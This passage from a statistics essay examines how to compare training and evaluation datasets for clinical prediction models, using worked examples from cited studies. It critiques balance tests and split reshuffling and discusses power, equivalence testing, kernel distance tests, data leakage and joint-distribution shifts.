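A table with no significant differences may be the result of reshuffling the data until no test was significant. With 20 independent features, a sound random split has a 36% chance of showing no significant difference, so it takes about three attempts on average to get a clean table. With 47 features it takes about eleven, which is still only a few seconds of computing. Readers cannot tell from the table that the researcher discarded the other splits. Reshuffling also defeats the tests' one legitimate use, which is to warn of a fault in the split, because the researcher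 discards any real warning along with the false alarms.

The reshuffling also does little to make the two parts more alike. Under random splitting, the gap between the two means of a feature, divided by its standard error, approximately follows a standard normal distribution. Keeping only the splits in which this value lies between −1.96 and 1.96 reduces its variance from 1 to

1 − 2 × 1.96 × φ(1.96) / 0.95 ≈ 0.76,

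where φ(1.96) ≈ 0.058 is the height of the normal curve at 1.96. The typical gap therefore shrinks by only about 13%.

Imai and colleagues discuss the same habit in experiments, where researchers sometimes repeat the random assignment until the groups look balanced. They point out that this amounts to rejection sampling, which means drawing at random and discarding any draw that fails a condition. It is an inefficient version of blocking, which means grouping people by important characteristics and then assigning them at random within each group. The equivalent for datasets is a stratified split. Jiang and colleagues stratified by outcome, so patients with the infection made up the same share of both parts. A researcher who cares about balance on age or sex can stratify by those as well, which gives a much closer match than reshuffling, and report this in the paper.

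Reshuffling for balance probably biases the score only a little. It makes the evaluation patients slightly more similar to the training patients than new patients from the same population would be, which could make the score slightly too optimistic. Reshuffling based on the score itself is much worse, and Collins and colleagues compare it to p-hacking, which means repeating an analysis until it gives a significant result.

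A single random split can be unlucky. In *MDAS*, Ghosh, Karmakar and colleagues (2022) fitted a line predicting the weight of 4,177 abalones, a kind of shellfish, from their height. Two of the animals were extreme. The line fitted the evaluation data well when both were in the training data, and much worse when one was in the evaluation data. Ghosh and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the training and evaluation data, comparing it with the distances that many random splits produce, and using the resulting p-value to sort splits into "good" and "bad".

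This is a reasonable way to check a split that somebody else made or that a fixed rule produced. If it is used to filter random splits, a threshold of 0.05 would label one sound split in twenty as bad. Ghosh and colleagues also warn against constructing a split to make the two sets similar, because even a poor model can do well on a carefully constructed split. They cite evidence that two popular methods for choosing representative training data misjudge performance, because the methods take the most typical examples first and leave an unrepresentative remainder for evaluation. Averaging the score over many random splits, as in cross-validation, reduces the effect of an unlucky split more directly, but it requires fitting the model many times.

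### External data and the smallest detectable difference

With an external dataset, the question is how large a difference could exist without the test finding it.

The answer is simplest in terms of the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. Call its true value δ, and let the datasets contain n and m independent patients with about the same standard deviation. The t statistic then approximately follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on

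δ / √(1/n + 1/m).

The test rejects when t is beyond ±1.96. For 80% power, 80% of the curve has to lie above 1.96, so its centre must be 0.84 higher still, at 2.80. (The chance of rejecting in the wrong direction is negligible.) Setting the centre equal to 2.80 gives the smallest standardised difference that the test will detect 80% of the time:

δ = 2.8 × √(1/n + 1/m).

The schizophrenia study had 275 people in its training data and 356 in its external dataset, so the smallest difference it could detect with 80% power at the 5% significance level was about 0.22 standard deviations. For age, which had a standard deviation of about 9.6 years, that is a gap of about 2.2 years. The test would miss a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations about three times out of four. A Bonferroni correction for the study's 20 features would have raised the smallest detectable difference to about 0.31 standard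 deviations.

Xiong and colleagues compared 4,418 training records with an external dataset of 200 patients from a hospital in Nantong, China. The formula gives 0.20, hardly better than in the schizophrenia study despite the far larger training set, because the smaller dataset sets the limit. Even with infinitely many training records, the formula would give 2.8/√200 = 0.198.

Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A nomogram integrating ultrasound features of the primary tumor*, had even fewer patients. They predicted how far breast cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, building their model on 175 patients who had surgery in 2023 and 2024 and testing it on 86 who had surgery in 2025. No characteristic differed significantly between the two groups, and they concluded that the groups were "highly consistent". However, they could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.37 standard deviations.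 One of the model's three predictors is whether the lymph nodes look suspicious on ultrasound, which was true of 74% of the first group and 66% of the second. The p-value for this difference is 0.177, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 4 percentage points to a fall of 20, so the data are compatible with both no change and a large one.

The last column below converts each limit into percentage points, for a characteristic that about 40% of patients have.

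| Comparison | Patients or records | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time, in standard deviations | Same limit in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, Li and colleagues | 175 and 86 | 0.37 | 18 |
| Schizophrenia study | 275 and 356 | 0.22 | 11 |
| Heart disease, Xiong and colleagues | 4,418 and 200 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Heart ultrasound, Bana and colleagues | 40,000 and 30,597 | 0.02 | 1 |

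Even a p-value close to 1 does not show that two populations have the same mean. In Xiong and colleagues' data, mean systolic blood pressure is 133.51 mmHg in both the training and the external data, with p = 0.996, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 2.7 mmHg in each direction. The means may be close enough for most purposes, but that conclusion comes from the interval, not the p-value. The external patients were also 16 years older on average than the training patients, and 27.5% of them had diabetes, compared with 2.3% of the training patients, so a match on one feature is little evidence of a match on others.

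A researcher who wants to claim closeness can use an equivalence test instead, in which a small sample makes the claim harder to support.

### Trivial differences in large datasets

The last row of the table has the opposite problem. Mean body mass index was 28.4 in Bana and colleagues' training data and 28.1 in their evaluation data, with p < 0.0001. The standard deviation is about 5.8, so the gap of 0.3 is about 0.05 standard deviations, or less than a kilogram for someone 1.70 metres tall. The difference is still significant because its standard error is only 0.044, so the gap is almost seven standard errors from zero.

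If Bana and colleagues had kept only 300 of their evaluation patients, chosen at random, and found the same gap of 0.3, the p-value would have been about 0.38. With the sample sizes of the schizophrenia study, a true difference of 0.05 standard deviations would produce a significant result less than 10% of the time. The same population shift can therefore be reported as "highly significant" in one paper and "no significant difference" in another just because the number of patients differs.

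A significant result on a random split is informative because it exposes a fault in the split. It provides very little information when the two datasets come from different hospitals. Hospitals' patients differ slightly in almost every respect, and with tens of thousands of patients, nearly every feature will have a small p-value.

### The balance-test fallacy

Researchers who estimate treatment effects ran into this problem earlier. In an observational study, people who received a treatment may differ from those who did not, so researchers often use matching, which discards or repeats some people until the two groups have similar characteristics. To decide when the groups are similar enough, many run a t-test on each characteristic and stop when no difference is significant. Imai and colleagues call this the balance test fallacy and found it in economics, political science, medicine and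 statistics journals.

Their demonstration uses data from a programme to reduce school dropout, with 428 students from a school that took part and 434 from a comparison school. The two groups had different mathematics scores before the programme began, with a t statistic of 3.7. Imai and colleagues then discarded students from the comparison school at random, which cannot make the groups more alike on average. They repeated this 5,000 times for each number of discarded students and averaged the results. As they discarded more students, the t statistic fell to 1.6, which researchers would call insignificant, even though the average difference between the groups' scores stayed the same.

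The t statistic falls because discarding students increases the standard error. With the original sample sizes, t = 3.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.25 standard deviations. Discarding students doesn't change this gap, but t drops below 1.96 once only about 70 comparison students remain. Imai and colleagues found that the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also rose steadily as they removed students. A researcher relying on either test would wrongly conclude that discarding students at random had removed the difference between the groups.

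They give three further arguments. A t statistic depends on the number of people, the ratio of the group sizes and the variances, as well as the gap between the groups, so it can improve while the balance gets worse. Balance is a property of the people in the study, and researchers can calculate it exactly, so there is no wider population to infer about. No level of imbalance is safe in general. In a simple regression model, the bias from a characteristic equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the characteristic's effect on the outcome, so an insignificant gap in a strong predictor can cause more bias than a significant gap in a weak one.

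Imai and colleagues recommend measures of balance that describe the sample and do not change with its size, such as the difference in means or a comparison of the groups' quantiles. They mention an old rule of thumb that means should differ by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation, but say researchers should reduce the imbalance as far as they can. For published papers that report only tests, they suggest treating a small p-value as a reason to worry about balance, but not taking a large one as reassurance.

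Most of this carries over to training and evaluation data. A smaller external dataset makes a non-significant result more likely, just as discarding students did, and a small shift in a strong predictor may matter more to a model than a large shift in a weak one. The argument that there is no wider population carries over less well, because someone evaluating a model usually wants to know whether patients at the second hospital differ in general from those in the training data, which is a question about populations. A test is a legitimate way to look for evidence of such a difference, as long as nobody treats a non-significant result as proof of similarity.

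Researchers who run experiments have also defended balance tests. Kerwin and colleagues examined 69 randomised trials published in leading economics journals between 2021 and 2023 and found that 62 discussed balance tests. They cite two main justifications. A single random assignment can be unbalanced by chance, even though the method is unbiased on average, and the randomisation may not have happened as planned, for example when officials had reasons to interfere with it. Kerwin and colleagues consider a t-test or a standardised difference sufficient to judge the balance of one variable, but they want one overall test to judge whether the randomisation itself went wrong.

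The standard overall test can reject too often. Researchers fit a regression that predicts each person's group from all the features together, then use an F-test of whether every coefficient is zero. In Kerwin and colleagues' simulations with 500 people and 50 features, the most common version, which uses robust standard errors to handle unequal variances, rejected a true null hypothesis about 50% of the time at the 0.10 level. When they assigned people individually, the version that assumes equal variances rejected at the correct rate, and the robust versions also did so with about 5,000 people or with fewer than ten features. When they assigned whole clusters, such as villages, to a group, every version rejected too often.

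To fix this, they shuffle the group labels at random 500 times and compute the p-value from the shuffles, as in Liebenberg and colleagues' permutation test. This gave the correct false alarm rate in their simulations. They also applied it to two published experiments in which the standard F-test had rejected balance for some treatments, and found no significant imbalance in either.

The standard test rejects too often, which also affects how to read published results. In small samples, a test on a single feature tends to miss differences, while a standard joint test on many features and a few hundred rows may give a significant result when there is no difference.

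### What reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI (2024), the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, does not require these tests or p-values. It recommends that researchers evaluating a model describe how the distributions of important predictors and of the outcome compare with those in the development data. The explanatory paper for STROBE, a guideline for observational studies, advises against significance tests in descriptive tables. Bana and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both cite STROBE as their reporting guideline, but both include a column of p-values.

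A descriptive table can reveal most of the important problems. The means in Gu and colleagues' tables make the errors in oxygen saturation and haemoglobin obvious, and the percentages in Bana and colleagues' table show the faulty split. For each feature, readers need the mean or median, a measure of spread, the units and the amount of missing data in each dataset. A standardised difference with a confidence interval also shows how large the gap is and how precisely the study measured it.

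### When the same records are in both datasets

Similar distributions are desirable when estimating performance on more patients of the same kind, but the training and evaluation data also need to be independent. If some evaluation records are copies of training records, the model was trained on the answers, and its score will be too high. Two-sample tests will not detect this, because they measure differences between datasets, and copies make datasets more alike.

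Suppose that c of the m evaluation records are exact copies of different records among the n training records, and that all the other records are independent. The variance of the difference between the two means is then

σ² × (1/n + 1/m − 2c/(nm)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the feature. The usual formula leaves out the last term. With 1,000 records in each dataset and 500 copies, the true variance is half of what the t-test assumes, and the false alarm rate at the 0.05 level falls from 5% to about 0.6%. If the evaluation data are a complete copy of the training data, every difference is zero and every p-value is 1. The model's score is then simply its score on its own training data.

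Copies also arise within a single dataset, before the split. Suppose each patient has four visits and a researcher randomly assigns 70% of all visits to training. For each evaluation visit, there is about a 97% chance that the training data includes another visit by the same patient. A model may then recognise the patient instead of the disease. About one feature in twenty is still significant, as with a clean random split, so the table of p-values looks normal.

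Xiong and colleagues' study appears to have a less obvious form of this problem. They used data on 4,240 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. About 15% of these people had the outcome, so they balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer class. SMOTE picks a real patient, finds another with the same outcome and similar features, and places a new record somewhere on the line between them. They also used two cleaning steps that remove records near the boundary between the classes.

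After this, the training and internal evaluation data contained 6,312 records, about 2,000 more than there were people. This strongly suggests that Xiong and colleagues created the artificial records before splitting the data. The training data include 2,181 records with heart disease, but only about 630 people in the original data had it, so at least two-thirds of those records must be artificial. An artificial patient in the evaluation data may lie between two real patients in the training data, or very close to an artificial one there. The cleaning would also have removed hard cases from the evaluation data, which makes prediction easier than in practice.

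Their balance table shows no sign of the leak. Apart from the row with the swapped labels, only one of 14 characteristics, blood glucose, differed significantly between the two parts (p = 0.043). The scores do give some hint of the leak. The nearest-neighbours method predicts a patient's outcome from the most similar training records, so it benefits directly from near-copies. Its AUC was 0.939 on the internal evaluation data and 0.776 on the external patients. The AUC of the final model, which combines three other methods, fell from 0.977 to 0.929. Differences between the internal and external patients could explain part of these drops, so they do not measure the effect of the leak.

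Finding shared records requires looking for them directly. A researcher can check whether any patient identifier occurs in both datasets, search for identical rows, and measure the distance from each evaluation record to its nearest training record. If many of these distances are much smaller than the usual distance between a training record and its nearest neighbour from a different patient, the datasets probably share records. It is easier to prevent this by splitting the data by patient and creating artificial records only after the split and only from the training data.

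## Testing for closeness instead of difference

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that two datasets differ by at least a stated margin. A small p-value is then evidence that they differ by less. Researchers therefore need evidence to claim similarity, and a small study usually doesn't provide enough to claim either similarity or difference. A Type I error in this test is calling two datasets close when they differ by the margin or more.

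### Two one-sided tests

The primer *Equivalence Tests* recommends a procedure called two one-sided tests (TOST) because it is simple and many fields already use it. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the population means behind the training and evaluation data, and let M be the margin. The null hypothesis is that

μ₁ − μ₂ ≤ −M or μ₁ − μ₂ ≥ M.

The researcher tests each half separately, using the same standard error SE as in Welch's t-test:

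t₁ = (x̄₁ − x̄₂ + M) / SE and t₂ = (x̄₁ − x̄₂ − M) / SE.

In large samples, the data support closeness at the 0.05 level if t₁ is above 1.645 and t₂ is below −1.645. The overall p-value is the larger of the two one-sided p-values. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because closeness is claimed only when both reject. If the true difference is M or more in one direction, the test for that direction rejects at most 5% of the time, so a false claim of closeness is at most that likely.

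*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a confidence interval gives the same decision as the two one-sided tests. We conclude that the two means are close, at the 0.05 level, exactly when the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely between −M and M. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its own tail.

In the schizophrenia study, the mean ages in the training and external data differ by 0.80 years, with a standard error of 0.79. The 90% interval runs from −0.51 to 2.11 years. The conclusion depends on the margin:

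| Margin | In years | p-value | Closeness supported at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 training standard deviations | 1.08 | 0.36 | No |
| 0.2 pooled standard deviations | 1.92 | 0.08 | No |
| 0.2 training standard deviations | 2.16 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 0.36 pooled standard deviations | 3.45 | 0.0004 | Yes |

The pooled standard deviation averages the variances of the two datasets and is 9.6 years here, compared with 10.8 in the training data alone. Which of the two is used decides whether the study succeeds or fails with a margin of "0.2 standard deviations". With a margin of 1.08 years, the study could not have succeeded, because its 90% interval extends 1.31 years on either side of the observed difference and would not fit inside the margin even if the two sample means were identical.

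Passing the test shows only that the means are close. The ratio of the two age variances is 1.59 in the samples, with a 90% interval from about 1.3 to 1.9 if ages are roughly normal. With a margin of 2.16 years, the study's dataset of people with schizophrenia or depression passes more easily than the external dataset (p = 0.025), although its ages are far more spread out than those in the training data. A margin in pooled standard deviations would make passing even easier, because the wide spread raises the pooled standard deviation to 15.0 years and so widens a margin of 0.2 from 1.9 years to 3.0. Stating the margin in years avoids this widening.

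Tests for difference and for closeness can give any combination of results. In the earlier example of two hospitals with 200 patients each, the two-year gap in mean age was not significant, but its 90% interval runs from 0.0 to 4.0 years, which extends past a margin of 0.2 standard deviations (2.4 years). The study was too small to show either a difference or closeness. In Bana and colleagues' ultrasound data, mean body mass index differed significantly between the two parts, but the 90% interval for the difference, 0.23 to 0.37, is well within a margin of 0.1 standard deviations (0.58), so the means are also close.

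In Li and colleagues' breast cancer study, the 90% interval for the change in the share of patients with suspicious lymph nodes runs from a rise of 2 percentage points to a fall of 18. To call the two groups "highly consistent" on this predictor, Li and colleagues would have had to accept a margin of at least 18 points.

### How much data a claim of closeness needs

The next table gives the number of patients each dataset needs for an 80% chance of supporting closeness with TOST.

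| Margin, in standard deviations | If the true means are equal | If they differ by half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 130 | 380 |
| 0.2 | 430 | 1,240 |
| 0.1 | 1,710 | 4,950 |

The last column is more realistic for external data, because two hospitals rarely have exactly the same mean. In *Seeking evidence of absence*, Bilinski and Hatfield (2018) object to equivalence tests of modelling assumptions mainly because the tests often have too little power to rule out violations that matter in practice, even though they limit false claims correctly. Bilinski and Hatfield suggest sensitivity analyses, which examine how much the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

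Suppose a researcher claims that two datasets are close only if all 20 features pass a test for closeness. The researcher doesn't need a multiple-testing correction, because the claim can be wrong only if a feature that differs by more than its margin passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But if each feature has an 80% chance of passing and the features are independent, all 20 pass only about 1% of the time. Adding features therefore makes it harder to report that the datasets are alike, which reverses the incentive described earlier.

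### Who sets the margin

The margin determines what counts as "close", and it can't be derived statistically. *baymedr*, which describes software for such tests, leaves the choice to experts in the field or to regulatory guidelines. Pain research has an unusually good basis for choosing a margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* cites 9 mm on a 100 mm scale for lower back pain, because at that difference patients start to say they feel slightly better instead of the same.

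Often there is no such basis for choosing a margin. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, found no clear substantive grounds for one and used 0.10 standard deviations. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* used a margin of 0.6 and concluded that four versions of a test were parallel in response time. For the ages in the schizophrenia study, that margin would allow a gap of almost six years.

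For a prediction model, one reasonable way to set the margin is by how much a shift changes the predictions. In the logistic regression that Jin and colleagues published, HDL cholesterol has a coefficient of −1.66 per mmol/L, so raising every patient's level by 0.1 mmol/L would lower the predicted odds of schizophrenia by about 15%. A researcher who accepts a change in the odds of at most a factor of 1.1 would choose a margin of ln(1.1)/1.66 = 0.06 mmol/L, or roughly 0.19 standard deviations. The same rule gives 0.6 μg/mL for arginine, or roughly 0.12 standard deviations. Age is not in the final model, so a gap in mean age does not change the predictions directly, and this rule gives no basis for the margins in the first table. A single margin for every feature is therefore hard to justify. The rule also limits only the change in the predictions, which may still be wrong for the new patients.

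The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the data, whatever the margin is based on. Otherwise, if the test fails with a margin of 0.2 pooled standard deviations, it is easy to switch to 0.2 training standard deviations.

### The case for equivalence tests of balance

In political science, Hartman and Hidalgo (2018) argued in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests* that researchers should replace conventional balance tests with equivalence tests. Their null hypothesis is that the data are inconsistent with a valid research design, so the researcher has to show otherwise. They note that some researchers require a p-value above 0.15 or 0.2 before calling a comparison balanced, which is stricter but still treats a large p-value as proof of balance.

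One of their examples is a study of voters in Los Angeles whose polling places had moved. With millions of voters, even tiny differences between the groups were statistically significant, so the researchers had to argue in words that the differences were too small to matter. An equivalence test would have given that argument statistical support.

Some statisticians defend conventional balance tests by arguing that small samples also put the researcher at a disadvantage. They make the tests easier to pass but a significant treatment effect harder to find. Hartman and Hidalgo reply that this is no disadvantage to a researcher who hopes to show that an effect is negligible. People who evaluate models are usually in that position. They hope to find no difference between the patients in the two datasets and no drop in the score, and a small external dataset makes both easier to report.

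Hartman and Hidalgo prefer a version of the test with more power than TOST in small samples. It supports closeness when the absolute t statistic falls below a critical value from a noncentral F distribution. Even so, for the age data and a margin of 0.1 pooled standard deviations, it would support closeness only if the sample means differed by less than about 0.1 years. That would happen about 11% of the time if the population means were equal.

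They want researchers to choose margins from knowledge of the subject, and offer two fallbacks. The first is the size of the treatment effect in standard deviations. An imbalance larger than that could explain the whole effect if the characteristic were perfectly correlated with the outcome. The second is 0.36 pooled standard deviations. They take this value from a textbook on equivalence testing and cite older simulations in which imbalances of that size caused only minor bias. In their own simulations, a margin of 0.2 standard deviations was very conservative. The simulations concern bias in estimated treatment effects, so they do not justify 0.36 as a margin for prediction models.

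Critics object that any such margin is arbitrary. Hartman and Hidalgo accept Imai and colleagues' point that no level of imbalance is safe in general, so they recommend sensitivity analyses. They also propose reporting the equivalence confidence interval, which is the smallest symmetric margin that the data would support. For the ages, it is ±2.11 years, or 0.22 pooled standard deviations. It does not depend on the researcher's choice of margin, so readers can apply their own standard of closeness. Reporting it seems the best answer to the objection and adds one column to a table.

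### A tolerance for whole distributions

Closeness of means says nothing about spread, shape or the relationships between features. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, test closeness for all features at once. They build on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between joint distributions that relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two examples are. Let A be the average similarity between two examples from P, B the average between two examples from Q, and C the average between one example from each. Then

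MMD² = A + B − 2C.

They noticed that pairs of distributions with the same MMD can be easy or hard to tell apart. In one experiment they fixed MMD² at 0.005 and drew samples of 50. The p-values of a two-sample test fell as A and B grew, which happens when each distribution is more tightly concentrated. Their norm-adaptive MMD (NAMMD) takes this into account:

NAMMD = (A + B − 2C) / (4K − A − B),

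where K is the similarity of an example to itself, which is 1 for the common Gaussian kernel. The name comes from A and B, which are squared norms (lengths) of the vectors that represent P and Q. If A = B = 0.2 and C = 0.195, MMD² is 0.01 and NAMMD is 0.0028. If A = B = 0.8 and C = 0.795, MMD² is still 0.01 but NAMMD is 0.0042. The result always lies between 0 and 1 for the kernels that Zhou and colleagues consider.

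Their null hypothesis is that NAMMD is at most a tolerance ε, and the alternative is that it is larger. A permutation test does not work here. Shuffling examples between the datasets creates two groups with the same distribution, so it shows how large the statistic gets when the true distance is zero. The null hypothesis allows a distance of up to ε, and with enough data a permutation test would reject pairs that are well within the tolerance. Zhou and colleagues instead use the fact that, when the true distance is exactly ε, the estimate approximately follows a normal distribution centred on ε. With m examples in each dataset, they reject at the 0.05 level when the estimate exceeds

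ε + 1.645 × σ/√m,

where σ is a standard deviation estimated from the data.

A tolerance ε such as 0.004 means little by itself, so Zhou and colleagues take ε from a reference pair of datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable. For example, a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also works well on another image collection, Pascal VOC, so the distance between the two can serve as the tolerance for a new dataset if the researcher uses the same kernel for both comparisons. If no reference pair exists, they suggest adding noise to one dataset and setting ε from the largest amount that still seems negligible. In either case the test treats ε as known, so the p-value does not account for the error that comes from a small reference sample.

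Zhou and colleagues compared NAMMD on artificial shifts with a method from *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021). Both had to detect distances that exceeded the tolerance by the same amount. At the smallest tolerance, NAMMD detected the excess 93% of the time and the older method 80%, averaged over five datasets, but the two were almost equal at the largest. The gain over ordinary MMD was smaller, at most about three percentage points on average when both used the same kernel. The kernel mattered more, and in a simulation with two features, NAMMD's power was 92% at the best of five kernel widths, 52% at the width that a standard rule of thumb selects, and 8% at twice that width.

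The evidence on real shifts is mixed. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues used ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected to imitate the original ImageNet. They divided its 1,000 object classes into ten groups by how much an image classifier's confidence in the right answer changed between the two datasets. With one group as the reference, the test rejected about 5% of the time for groups with an equal or smaller change and more often for groups with a larger one, as it should.

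In another experiment, the test ordered four ImageNet variants the same way as the classifier's loss of accuracy on them. But the paper reports a larger loss for ImageNet-V2 (0.751) than for sketches (0.529), which is implausible because ImageNet-V2 was designed to resemble the original. The paper also reports a change in confidence of 0.684 for ImageNet-V2 as a whole but an average of only about 0.20 across the ten groups. These figures conflict if every class counts equally, because the overall change then cannot exceed the average. The ranking by accuracy loss is probably wrong, so the test's agreement with it is not evidence for the test.

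### The direction of the hypotheses

Despite the title of Zhou and colleagues' paper, a significant result from their test means that two datasets are too far apart. A non-significant result does not prove that they are close. Zhou and colleagues say to read it as "within tolerance" rather than "identical", but it may only mean that the sample was small. As the sample size m shrinks, the standard error σ/√m grows, so the estimate has to be further above the tolerance ε before the test rejects.

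In the age data, the observed means differ by 0.80 years, so a test cannot reject the null hypothesis that the true means differ by at most 1.08 years. TOST with the same margin gives p = 0.36, so we also cannot conclude that the true means are within 1.08 years of each other.

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, provide a test for whole distributions with the null hypothesis the right way round for a claim of closeness, namely that the MMD between P and Q is at least a margin θ. Their more reliable version rests on the triangle inequality. The true distance between P and Q cannot exceed the observed distance D between the two samples plus the distance from each sample to its own population. The last two distances are sampling error, and a bootstrap, which resamples each dataset many times, estimates a value q that their sum exceeds only 5% of the time. The test supports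 closeness when

D + q < θ.

This resembles checking that the upper end of a confidence interval lies below the margin. The triangle inequality usually overstates the distance, so the test is cautious and has less power.

Liu and Gandy also studied a simpler version that treats the estimate of MMD² as normally distributed. It has more power, but it gives too many false positives for closeness when θ is small, because estimates of a distance near zero are far from normally distributed. It also gave too many in an experiment on images of the handwritten digit 1 mixed with varying shares of the digit 3, where the bootstrap version controlled its error rate.

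For the margin, they propose the smallest θ that guarantees a chosen power, such as 80%, when P = Q. This is convenient but gives up much of the benefit of an equivalence test. Sampling error is larger in small datasets, so a small study gets a larger margin, and "close" then means only as close as the sample size allows the study to show. A better option is to take θ from a reference pair, as Zhou and colleagues do with ε, and use it in Liu and Gandy's test. The reference pair then sets the acceptable difference, and a small sample makes closeness harder to establish.

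### What tolerance costs

Testing whether two distributions are approximately equal can take many more examples than testing whether they are exactly equal. Canonne and colleagues worked out how many the approximate test needs for data with k categories. They measure distance as the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' category shares. The test must distinguish pairs at most ε₁ apart from pairs at least ε₂ apart, with a small chance of error in both directions. An answer of "close" therefore rules out a distance of ε₂ or more, up to that chance of error. Either answer is allowed for pairs in between.

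When both distributions are unknown, and ignoring constant factors, the number of examples required is at most

max(√k/ε₂², k^(2/3)/ε₂^(4/3)) + k × max(r, r²), where r = ε₁/ε₂².

The true requirement may be lower, but only the second term could shrink, by a factor of up to log k. With no tolerance, ε₁ is zero and the second term disappears.

The number of categories grows quickly when features are considered together. Twenty yes-or-no features have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. To distinguish identical distributions from ones at least 0.5 apart, the formula gives about 26,000 examples. If the test must also accept distributions up to 0.25 apart, the total rises to about 100,000, even with the most favourable value of the second term. When one distribution is known exactly, a test can allow ε₁ of up to about 0.001 in this example without increasing the order of the sample size, but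 few researchers would find that tolerance useful.

A tolerant test needs more data because it has to measure how large the difference is, while a test of exact equality only has to detect that one exists. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern for a vector of d average shifts, each measured with equal precision, with the total shift defined as the sum of their absolute sizes. Small tolerances require no extra data, larger ones gradually require more, and eventually testing becomes as hard as estimating the total shift itself. With 100 features, this last stage requires roughly ten times as much data as a test of exact equality, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

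Tests that sum squared shifts and tests that sum absolute shifts work equally well when the tolerance is zero, but with 100 features, the absolute version can accept a total shift about three times as large as the squared version can before it needs more data.

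## Why tests on single features miss joint differences

Even with a sensible margin and plenty of data, a test of one feature compares only that feature's marginal distribution, meaning its distribution ignoring all other features. Two datasets can have the same marginal distribution for every feature and still have different joint distributions.

Suppose that half the patients at each of two hospitals have diabetes, and half take a drug for high blood pressure. At the first hospital, the patients who take the drug are exactly those with diabetes. At the second, they are exactly those without it. A chi-squared test on diabetes finds no difference between the hospitals, because the proportion is 50% at both, and the same is true of a test on the drug. But patients who have diabetes and take the drug make up half of the first hospital's data and none of the second's.

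With more features, the marginals leave more of the joint distribution undetermined. Two yes-or-no features have four possible combinations, whose shares add up to 1, so three numbers describe their joint distribution. The marginals determine two of them. For 20 yes-or-no features, the joint distribution takes more than a million numbers to describe, and the marginals determine 20.

Sklar's theorem, which Abe Sklar published in 1959, separates the distribution of each feature, called its marginal, from the way the features depend on each other. Replacing each value of a continuous feature with its percentile spreads the feature evenly between 0 and 1, whatever its original distribution. A patient at the 90th percentile for age and the 20th for blood pressure becomes (0.9, 0.2). The pattern of which percentiles occur together remains, and statisticians call it the copula. According to the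 theorem, the marginals and the copula together determine the joint distribution. Any copula can go with any set of marginals, so the copula cannot be inferred from the marginals, even if they are known exactly.

### A correlation that changes sign

Let x₁ and x₂ be two blood measurements, expressed in standard deviations from the mean, that each follow a standard normal distribution in both the training and evaluation data. Their correlation is +0.8 in the training data, so patients with a high value of one usually have a high value of the other. In the evaluation data it is −0.8.

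The null hypothesis is true for every test on x₁ or x₂ alone, so a t-test, an F-test or a KS test at the 0.05 level will reject about 5% of the time, whether the datasets contain a hundred patients or a hundred million. With enough data, an equivalence test will correctly conclude that each feature's means are within any margin the researcher chooses. But comparing the correlation between x₁ and x₂ in the two datasets would reveal the change more than 90% of the time with only ten patients from each.

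The datasets are in fact easy to tell apart. Pick a patient at random from either dataset with equal probability, and guess "training" if the product x₁x₂ is positive and "evaluation" if it is negative. Two standard normal features with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is 79.5% for ρ = 0.8. In the evaluation data they have opposite signs equally often, so the guess is right 79.5% of the time. No rule can do better. The ratio of the training density to the evaluation density at any point is e^(4.44 x₁x₂), which exceeds 1 exactly when the product is positive.

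The change in correlation can also have a large effect on a model's output. Suppose a model scores each patient as x₁ + x₂ and flags anyone who scores above 2. The variance of the score is 1 + 1 + 2ρ.

| | Training data | Evaluation data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation of each feature | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Patients with x₁ above 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Correlation between x₁ and x₂ | +0.8 | −0.8 |
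| Patients with x₁ and x₂ of the same sign | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| Variance of the score x₁ + x₂ | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Patients flagged (score above 2) | 14.6% | 0.08% |

Of 10,000 patients from each population, the model would flag about 1,460 in training and about 8 in evaluation, because the two measurements tend to be high together in the training population, while a high value of one is mostly offset by a low value of the other in the evaluation population.

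Because the score combines both features, a single-column test on the score can detect a difference that the same test on x₁ or x₂ cannot. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of the score is about 0.24, which reaches the KS test's rejection threshold with roughly 60 patients in each dataset. This depends on the model, since a score that used only x₁ would have the same distribution in both datasets. Tests that compare all features at once can find the difference without relying on a particular score.

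### Classifiers that only add up the features

A domain classifier is a model trained to tell which of two datasets an example came from. If it does better than chance on new examples, the datasets differ. Logistic regression, an obvious choice, can't detect a difference that lies only in how the features are related unless it includes interaction terms, even though it uses all the features together.

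Such a regression models the log-odds that a patient comes from the evaluation data as

b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂.

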